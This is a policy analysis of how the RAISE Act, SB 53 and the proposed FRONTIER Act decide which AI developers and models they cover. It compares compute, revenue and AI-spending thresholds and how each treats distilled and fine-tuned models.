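The same definition could have helped the biggest laboratories. The Act didn't define a final run, so a laboratory that did its pre-training and RL separately could have argued that only the RL counted. Even without that argument, the definition excluded much of its spending. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90% of the cost comes before the final run. At that share, a developer could have spent nearly $1 billion on a model without meeting the $100 million condition.

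### Where the $5 million applied

Commentaries disagree about where the $5 million test appears. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) and a July 2025 article in the National Law Review place it in the distillation clause. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) places it in the definition of a large developer, as a minimum cost for at least one of the developer's frontier models.

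The Future of Privacy Forum and the National Law Review are right about the law as passed. In the first two versions of the New York State Senate bill, S. 6953 and 6953-A, the $5 million threshold was part of the definition of a large developer. The third version, 6953-B, moved it to the distillation clause, which originally had no minimum cost. The 2026 amendment confirms that the third version became law, because it repeals the text proposed in "S. 6953-B". Cooley also says the amendment removed an annual audit and a section on employee protections. Both were in the earlier versions but not in 6953-B, which suggests that Cooley worked from an earlier text.

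Moving the test mattered more to large laboratories than to start-ups. Under the earlier versions, any model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model, even if the distillation cost $1,000. A large developer would have had to meet the Act's requirements for every small distillation experiment it released. The final version excluded distilled models that cost $5 million or less. A start-up was unlikely to have duties under any of the versions, because each applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models.

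### Whom the distillation clause would have reached

At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 8.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its distilled Llama on 9 to 13 billion tokens, so a developer using its method would have needed at least 650 times as many to reach the $5 million minimum. Training the teacher model would also have needed more than 10^26 operations, far more than V3 and R1 used. The Gemini model used as the teacher for s1-32B may or may not have met that condition, but training s1-32B itself cost $14, far below the minimum.

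A company that only distilled other companies' models would have become a large developer after spending more than $100 million on distillation, counting only models that cost over $5 million each. Few small developers could afford to reach that total, whether through 20 models at just over $5 million each or one model costing more than $100 million.

The clause mainly applied to laboratories distilling their own frontier models. A laboratory might train a very large model, use it as a teacher, and sell a smaller model that is cheaper to run. If training the smaller model took less than 10^26 operations, a rule based only on that training would not cover it, even though it had learned from a model the Act covered. The distillation clause covered such smaller models, while the $5 million test exempted small projects.

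The definition of distillation would have been hard to apply. It covered only supervised learning in which a smaller model learns from a larger one and ends up with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that its small model was much weaker than the larger one, and the regulator would have had to compare the two. The definition probably excluded reinforcement learning in which the larger model only scored answers, and it probably also excluded training a model on the answers of another model the same size.

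### The March 2026 amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which adopts California's definitions almost word for word.

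| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Model distilled from a frontier model | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates |
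| Other developers of frontier models | No duties | Basic transparency and incident reports |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as narrowing the group of developers with the heaviest duties. The amendment also extends lighter duties to some developers that the June version left out. A developer training with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation could reach 10^26 operations for about $70 million, which would not meet the old cost condition. Under the amended Act, that developer is a frontier developer whatever its revenue. This change will affect more small companies over time, because the price of 10^26 operations keeps falling while the compute threshold is fixed.

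Removing the distillation clause reopens the gap it had closed. The new definition of training compute includes fine-tuning and RL but doesn't mention the training of a teacher model. "Deploy" also now means making a frontier model available to a third party, whereas the June version generally included a developer's own use of the model. A developer could therefore keep a very large model to itself and sell a distilled version trained with 5 × 10^25 operations without publishing a transparency report for either. A regulator might argue that the distilled version is a "substantially modified version" of the teacher and so requires a report, but that is hard to argue when the developer trained the smaller model from separate parameters.

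A laboratory with revenue above $500 million would still have to publish how it manages the risks of using the larger model internally. The public would learn about the laboratory's general methods, but not necessarily about the model it sold.

### Whose operations count in California

SB 53, the narrower law California passed after the SB 1047 veto, defines the model and the developer separately. In Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing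 power to meet the same threshold.

Under the first definition, a company counts its own RL as well as its pre-training. If it pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 on RL, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model is over the threshold. California therefore rejected Heim and Koessler's suggestion to count only pre-training, at least for work that one company does from start to finish.

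The start-up that adds 10^23 operations to an open model of 2 × 10^26 is a harder case. On a cumulative reading, the original run counts towards the model's total, so the start-up has trained a frontier model. The run also counts towards the start-up's total, because the definition of a developer refers back to the model's compute specification. On an own-compute reading, the start-up has modified a frontier model but is not a frontier developer, because it used only a thousandth of the required computing power itself.

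The text favours the own-compute reading. It lists the computing power a person has used as a separate condition from having trained a frontier model. If another company's training counted, everyone who fine-tuned a model above 10^26 would automatically meet the computing-power condition. A supporter of the cumulative reading could reply that the condition is meant to include developers that have started a large training run but not finished it. That explains the words "intends to use", but not why the legislature tied the computing power to the person rather than to the model.

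The law's purpose supports the same conclusion. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis written just before the final votes, describes the main targets as developers that "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power" and have large revenues. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the thresholds as a way to cover the largest developers without burdening smaller ones. A start-up that spends $140,000 on fine-tuning doesn't fit either description.

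The two readings give different results for several kinds of developer:

| Developer | Base model's compute | Own compute | Own cost at $2 | Frontier developer if only own compute counts? | If all compute counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^23 | $140,000 | No | Yes |
| Firm retraining a large base | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | $70 million | No | Yes |
| Firm retraining a smaller base | 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | $70 million | No | Yes |
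| Firm doing most of the training itself | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | $168 million | Yes | Yes |

Even on the cumulative reading, the start-up's duties would be modest. Before releasing the model, it would have to publish basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions, all of which could go in an ordinary model card. It would also have to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. SB 1047 would have required much more of a developer.

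The cumulative reading would matter more to a large company that does little AI training. Under it, a retailer with revenue of $2 billion would become a large frontier developer by spending the same $140,000 to fine-tune the same open model for customer service. It would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report to the state, normally every three months, on any assessment of risks from using the model internally. Only the own-compute reading would spare the retailer these duties, because its revenue is too high for the revenue test to exclude it.

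But the own-compute reading leaves out firms that change a model substantially. SB 1047 would have made the firm that spent $70 million retraining a large base responsible for the result. Under SB 53, that firm has no duties, and the base model's developer has none for changes that others make. With the smaller base, the combined total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result could be a frontier model with no frontier developer. SB 1047 had the same problem. The EU rule would make the firm with the smaller base a provider, because its own training used 83% as much compute as the base's, but not the firm with the larger base, for which the figure is 25%.

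None of the derived models from DeepSeek, TNG, the s1 team or Cursor is a test of this distinction, because even Composer 2.5 probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including those used to train its base.

New York copied the definitions, so its law has the same ambiguity. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. Davis Wright Tremaine recommends that an organisation ask whether its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, which fits the own-compute reading. It says more firmly that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act and could use them to clarify how fine-tuners should count compute. No California agency has a comparable power.

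### The argument for revenue

Appenzeller and Perault argued for revenue thresholds in May 2025, a few months before California settled on $500 million. They contrast training a model with constructing a large building, where a high cost usually means a large developer and it is easy to tell who paid. Neither is reliably true of AI models, because small teams raise large sums for training and several companies may have paid for the work behind one model, as with DeepSeek's distilled Llama.

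Under a revenue test, a regulator can check the developer's accounts without tracing which earlier models its model was built on. Appenzeller and Perault add that by the time a company earns substantial revenue, it has customers and can pay for lawyers and auditors. Training costs come earlier, when a start-up may have little money left for anything else. They also compare AI models to Linux, an operating system with so many contributors that nobody could sensibly divide up its development cost. Governments generally regulate what companies do with such software rather than how they write it, and Appenzeller and Perault want the same approach for AI.

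This is a strong argument for using revenue to judge which developers can afford the duties. It is less relevant to which models are dangerous. California and New York use the number of training operations to decide which models to cover, and revenue only to decide how much those models' developers must do. Earlier laws used one number for both decisions.

A revenue threshold can still be set too low. Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal that would have exempted only companies with revenue of up to $5 million, which they think would catch many start-ups. They also criticise as too low a 2023 proposal from the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for any model with more than 1 billion parameters. Two years later, widely used open models had up to 670 billion. A threshold based on technology may therefore go out of date faster than one based on revenue.

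They suggest as models two thresholds far higher than California's, a $550 billion cutoff from a congressional competition bill and a $100 billion revenue cutoff that a Texas proposal would have used. The Texas figure is 200 times California's and would exempt almost any developer that wasn't already one of the world's largest companies.

Appenzeller and Perault work for a16z, which has a financial interest in this because it invests in start-ups. According to the disclosures below the essay, some of the information a16z publishes comes from its portfolio companies. A high revenue threshold would most benefit a company that has raised and spent a great deal but hasn't sold much yet. Under a training-cost threshold, the same company could have duties as soon as it trained a large model. a16z could therefore benefit in the case where a revenue test works worst, though that doesn't make the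 argument wrong.

### Rich laboratories with little revenue

Suppose a laboratory raises $2 billion from investors and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $421 million at the standard conversion. The laboratory uses the model only for its own research and has almost no revenue. It would have been a large developer under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, but it is only a frontier developer under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, regardless of how much money it has.

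It therefore doesn't have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk or send the state its assessments of internal use, and it doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model. It must still report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the public might never learn that the model exists.

Appenzeller and Perault argue that money raised for training doesn't show that a company can afford compliance, and warn that companies may still have very high costs after they start earning revenue. That argument is reasonable for a start-up that has spent its last $5 million on a model, but less convincing for a laboratory that can spend $421 million on one run, since writing down how it manages the risks would cost a small fraction of that. A revenue test measures commercial success well, but investment can make a company large long before it succeeds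 commercially. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would not give this laboratory the heavier duties either, because a company must meet a $50 million revenue test as well as the test of AI spending, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Timing creates a milder version of the problem because both states use revenue from the preceding calendar year. A developer with no sales in 2026 and $3 billion in revenue in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, unless its affiliates had enough revenue. AI products can gain users quickly, so the lighter duties could apply in the year a model spreads fastest.

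### Large companies that earn their money elsewhere

The opposite case is a bank or carmaker with revenue of $50 billion and a small AI division. If the division trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the whole company's revenue counts and the full duties apply. That makes sense if the purpose is to identify companies that can afford to comply. If the division trains only models below that compute threshold, the company isn't a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

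A company can't avoid the revenue test simply by putting its AI work in a subsidiary, because both laws add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, whether directly or through other companies. The first version of the RAISE Act instead required courts to make affiliated companies share liability if they had structured themselves to avoid it and that structure would stop the state from recovering penalties. Counting affiliates' revenue is simpler because nobody has to prove why a company set up a subsidiary.

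The definition depends on what counts as control, which neither law's definitions explain. A cloud company might own 30% of a laboratory, provide most of its computing and be its only important customer. If this doesn't amount to control, the cloud company's revenue doesn't count toward the $500 million threshold, and the laboratory could fall below it while having the resources of a very large company.

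Acquisitions raise another question of timing. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys a small frontier developer in June, the most natural reading is that the developer becomes large immediately, because the two are now affiliates and their combined revenue the year before was above the threshold. A lawyer could argue that the new duties should wait until January because the two weren't affiliates in the previous year. The first reading serves the law's purpose better, since the buyer can already pay for compliance in June.

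The result is less clear if the buyer takes only the model. Under the New York State Senate's June 2025 text, the buyer became the large developer if the original developer sold it all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model. An ordinary open-source licence would not have had this effect, because the original developer keeps its rights. The amended definitions have no such rule, and both states now define a frontier developer as a person who trained or began training the model. A wealthy company could therefore buy a finished frontier model and argue that it had never trained one.

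New York would at least have a chance of learning about a sale, because its law, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. But a seller too small to have filed a statement would have none to renew, so if a small laboratory sold its model to a large company, possibly neither would have to tell the state.

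### Applying SB 53 and reviewing its definitions

The revenue threshold in SB 53 is a recent compromise, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The bill originally set the threshold at $100 million. The legislature raised it to $500 million and required a less demanding transparency report from developers below it. A developer with revenue of $300 million would have had the full duties under the original threshold but now has only the lighter ones.

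Which companies to regulate is still an open question. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 paper by Ziosi and twelve others for the Carnegie Endowment, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk. The paper describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, and the state checks their claims.

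That purpose weakens the case for exempting a rich laboratory with no revenue. Even without customers, the laboratory may have useful knowledge about advanced models that the state can't get from anyone else. Ziosi also warns that California will have to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. A laboratory working on such systems could use its models internally for a long time without selling them, and would then have few disclosure duties under a revenue test.

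AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 takes this approach to safety practices, which each company describes in its own framework and can revise. But its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue are written into the statute, so only the legislature can change them.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The department must consider recent evidence and recommend any changes to the legislature, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and SB 1047 would have let an agency change its compute thresholds.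 The final version of SB 53 gives companies more certainty, but a mistaken threshold could remain in force for years if the legislature doesn't act on the department's advice.

The review could settle how the law treats fine-tuners by adding one sentence on whether a base model's compute counts towards the new developer's total. Excluding that compute would protect both the start-up and the retailer. It would also leave out the firm that spent $70 million retraining a large base, so the legislature might want a separate threshold for heavy modification, like the one in SB 1047. A similar addition could cover the buyers of finished models.

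New York's regulator must publish its own yearly report from 2028, including any recommended changes to the law. Other states may copy the definitions before either review has much effect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, along with the laws in California and New York, as signs of a growing consensus on published safety frameworks. Illinois has since enacted its bill, SB 315. The law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit costs far more than publishing a model card, so classifying developers correctly will matter more in Illinois.

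## The FRONTIER Act: counting all of a company's AI spending

A revenue test lets a laboratory with billions from investors but few customers avoid most duties. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, adds a test of how much a company has spent on developing AI over three years, across all its models. That total includes only what the company itself paid, so a start-up that downloads a free base model doesn't have to find out what the base cost to train. But the bill still uses 10^26 training operations to decide which developers it covers, which again raises the question of whose operations count. The heavier duties also apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a laboratory with few customers still avoids them.

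### Three tiers of developer

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four cosponsors. It is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets these tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Model cards and incident reports |
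| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Also a published risk framework and a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Also continuing assessment by an outside organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed |

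Both dollar amounts cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

The sponsors changed their minds about revenue within weeks. Their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. State laws have no revenue minimum for their lightest duties. The draft defined "large" developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to a news report on ArcaMax. A laboratory with no revenue would have had no duties under the draft but has the lightest duties under the July bill.

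The new revenue condition is also much easier to meet. Fifty million dollars over three years averages about $17 million a year, while California and New York require $500 million in one year, 30 times as much. Because the bill tests the totals on the first day of every month, a developer whose sales rose suddenly would count as large within weeks rather than the following January. It would then have 90 days to publish its framework, or until a year after the bill became law if that was later.

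### What counts as spending

The bill counts money "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. The money counts whether the company's accounts treat it as an immediate expense or spread it over several years. Salaries for AI researchers and the cost of failed experiments seem to count too.

Counting all of a company's AI spending removes most of the work of tracing which models a derived model was built from. The roughly $14 million of computing that Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.3 would add nothing to DeepSeek's total, because DeepSeek didn't pay for it. DeepSeek's total would include its spending on V3, R1 and all its unpublished experiments. A three-person start-up that made a similar model from the free versions of R1 and Llama would count its own $15,000 to $30,000 of computing, plus wages. The two companies would have very different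 totals for nearly the same model, as they should under a test of company size.

The test resembles Casper and colleagues' first two principles, which count everything the developer spends and exclude free resources from others. It is harder to evade by publishing a half-finished model and then reusing it as a free resource, because a company's earlier spending stays in its total for 36 months, whereas Casper and colleagues suggest six months for a developer's own releases.

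The bill departs from their principles by counting spending on safety work, including security and evaluation, so a company that tests its models more thoroughly reaches the next tier slightly sooner. With a threshold of $1 billion, this will rarely change a company's tier, but a company near the threshold could avoid an audit by testing less.

If a developer pays for its base model, the price can still count toward its total. Cursor got access to Kimi K2.5 through a commercial partnership, and any fee it paid Moonshot would probably count as development spending. The amount a start-up paid for a larger model's answers to use in distillation would probably count too. Neither company would need to know what the other model cost to train, because it would count the price it paid.

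Some accounting problems remain. If a laboratory buys $1.5 billion of chips and uses 60% of their time for training and research and the rest to serve customers, only $900 million is development spending. That is under the threshold, and the laboratory has a reason to choose a low estimate of the development share. The bill counts amounts paid or incurred, regardless of how a company spreads them in its books. Chips bought four years ago might therefore add nothing even if they still run every day, whereas a laboratory that rents the same chips would count every month's rent. An auditor can settle such questions from one company's own records, but no one could have determined from DeepSeek's records how many tokens Meta used.

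### A company's total and a model's cost

Developers test data mixtures, model designs and training methods in many smaller runs before they commit to a large one, and some large runs fail. They may use the results of one experiment in five later models or in none. A rule based on a model's cost has to divide the spending on experiments and failed runs among models or ignore it, as the version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025 does. A company's total AI spending includes it without assigning it to particular models.

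Appenzeller and Perault of a16z say up to 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, only a minority of it on the final training runs of models it released. If the 90% figure were right for OpenAI, those runs would have cost about $500 million. The two estimates are compatible, but "a minority" could also mean 30%, and OpenAI was doing far more research than a firm that adapts a base model with a known recipe. The 90% is best taken as a figure near the upper end for leading laboratories.

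The share matters a good deal near the bill's second tier. Take a developer that crosses 10^26 operations with a single run in three years, at the standard cost of $140 million:

| Final run as a share of all AI spending | Total AI spending | At least $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.4 billion | Yes |
| 30% | $467 million | No |
| 50% | $280 million | No |

A developer that copies published methods and gets its training run right the first time could therefore stay in the lowest tier, while a rival that experiments more to produce the same model lands in the second. This is awkward if the tiers are supposed to follow risk, but it seems right as a measure of an organisation's size, since the rival spends five times as much.

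### Modified models and the lowest tier

The FRONTIER Act's spending test applies only to companies that already qualify as frontier developers, which depends on the number of computing operations used in training. Like SB 53, the bill counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But SB 53's definition of a developer also sets a separate condition on the computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use", which is the best evidence that a fine-tuner need count only its own operations. The FRONTIER Act has no such separate condition and defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold.

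That phrase could describe what the entity used or what went into the model. I would not be surprised to see lawyers argue either.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) suggests the second reading, since it omits the phrase and describes a frontier developer as any entity that has trained "such a model". On that reading, anyone who fine-tunes an open model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer.

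The bill also uses the term "substantial modification" both in deciding when a developer must publish a new disclosure and in counting operations. It defines the term as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new risk assessment. That definition suits the disclosure rule but makes little sense in a count of operations, because releasing weights takes no training. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to write criteria for substantial modifications, which would be a natural place to deal with fine-tuners as well.

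### Three developers

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open model, a laboratory trains a very large model but sells almost nothing, and a product company trains many medium-sized models.

| | Start-up | Laboratory | Product company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Open base of 2 × 10^26, plus 1 × 10^23 of its own | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |
| AI spending over 36 months | $3 million | $1.8 billion | $4 billion |
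| Revenue over 36 months | $2 million | Almost none | $90 billion |
| Tier | None, or the lowest if the base's compute counts | Lowest | None |

The start-up avoids the heavier duties however the bill is interpreted. Its fine-tuning run costs about $140,000, and it would need more than 7,000 such runs in three years to spend $1 billion. The retailer with $2 billion in revenue that fine-tunes an open model for customer service avoids them too. If SB 53 counts the base's compute, California gives that retailer the full duties of a large frontier developer. Under the federal bill, it could be in the lowest tier at most, because it has spent so little on AI.

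The laboratory easily passes the spending test but fails the revenue test, so it would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $20 billion. It would not publish a risk framework or hire an auditor. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend its model in an emergency, but no outside assessor would warn of one.

The second tier's revenue condition does not seem to protect anyone who needs it. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can pay for an audit, and no small developer has spent that much. Without the condition, the tier would cover the laboratory and still not affect the start-up or the retailer.

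The laboratory might also cross the revenue line by accident, because the bill doesn't define gross revenue. A bank balance of $1 billion at 4% earns $40 million a year, so interest alone would pass $50 million in 15 months. The laboratory would reply that companies usually report interest separately from revenue.

The bill counts affiliates' revenue, so a laboratory with a rich parent company should count as large. But it defines affiliates as entities that control each other, or share an owner, "through an intermediary", and doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns the laboratory directly. The omission is probably a drafting slip, because the California and New York definitions cover both direct and indirect control.

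The product company is by far the largest of the three, but it has no duties because none of its models reaches 10^26 operations. Cursor's Composer 2.5 probably falls below that threshold too. If the product company built its next model by adding 5 × 10^25 operations to an open base of 6 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. Counting the base would then move the company from no duties to the second tier, or to the top tier if it had spent $10 billion. Whether the Act is read to count the base therefore matters far more to this company than to the start-up, which at worst would have to produce a model card and some incident reports.

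### Regulating companies instead of models

The FRONTIER Act goes part of the way towards regulating AI companies rather than individual models, much as bank regulators supervise a bank as a whole instead of examining each loan. Several of the risks depend on how the company is run. Thieves can steal a model's weights if its developer's security is poor, and a model that is never sold can still do damage inside the company that made it. Companies also last longer than models. Cursor releases improved versions of its model several times a day, and a regulator that had to classify each one would never catch up. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

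A test based on a company's spending will also stay useful longer than a compute threshold. However cheap computing becomes, a firm that has spent $1 billion will still be large, apart from the effect of inflation.

Once a company releases a model's weights publicly, a small team can modify them, and regulators can't judge what the modified model can do from the size of the team. Spending tests don't help with a case like s1-32B, where $14 of training roughly doubled a maths score. If dangerous abilities become that cheap to add, regulating large companies will cover the developer of the base model, where the ability originates, but not the person who brings it out.

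The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, draws the opposite conclusion from many of the same facts. It objects that models with identical capabilities can fall under different rules because distillation passes on ability so cheaply. It also cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It proposes to keep regulating models but define the frontier by capability, with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) updating the definition. That would treat a distilled model and its teacher alike if they were equally capable. It would also require testing small developers' models to find out which ones qualify, and thresholds exist to avoid that testing.

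The FRONTIER Act mixes the two approaches. A large developer's risk framework only has to cover its "frontier models", so even a company in the top tier could leave out a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The regulator also could not correct this later, because the Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, and to aim for thresholds that include the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. Yet the Under Secretary could only raise the compute threshold as more models exceed it, not lower it to account for better algorithms.

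### The October dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Independent evaluators, whom the laboratories could pay, would examine the companies and their models.

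David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, criticized the draft's compute threshold the next day. In a post reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 operations is still the frontier and predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he contrasted the threshold with the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models and argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms.

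He has a point about falling prices. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million now and may cost about $3 million in five years, which plenty of start-ups can raise. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration if the threshold applies to firms that do this much training themselves, since the median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

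Sacks's objection becomes much more plausible if the count includes the compute used to train the base model. Every firm that fine-tuned an open model above 10^25 operations would then exceed the threshold, even if it had spent only $100. The objection therefore depends on whether the base counts, which is the same question the state laws raise, and on whether exceeding the compute threshold would be enough to trigger duties. If the law also required $1 billion in AI spending, it would not cover any start-up of ordinary size.

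Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic then said it would revise the draft. A bill with a low compute threshold can cover many companies and still require little of them, so Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right.

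### Trahan's revision and two newer bills

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In the clearest change, the new version leaves stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The July bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, as the think tank FAI explains. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

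A firm that retrained an open model might have to apply the federal spending test, California's revenue test and any state's interpretation of whose operations count. It would then have to follow whichever result was strictest.

Hashim and colleagues compare the revision with the SAFE AI Act (a bipartisan discussion draft) and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. They say the bills cover "advanced" or "frontier" models, but give no compute or spending thresholds for any of the three. The bills would grant sharply different powers, however, which affects how much a definition matters.

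MONITOR would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. If a fine-tuned version of an approved model counted as a new model, a start-up would have to wait for permission to release $140,000 worth of changes. Under the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, the same misclassification would mean some paperwork. A licensing law therefore needs a clear rule on modifications much more than a transparency law does.

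SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing frontier models. Those powers suit large companies, since the government could hardly place an evaluator in each of the thousands of teams that modify open models. But the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a start-up fine-tunes an open model and the result breaks into a stranger's computer, a court would have to decide whether the start-up or the base model's developer was responsible, and it could not decide that from their total AI spending.
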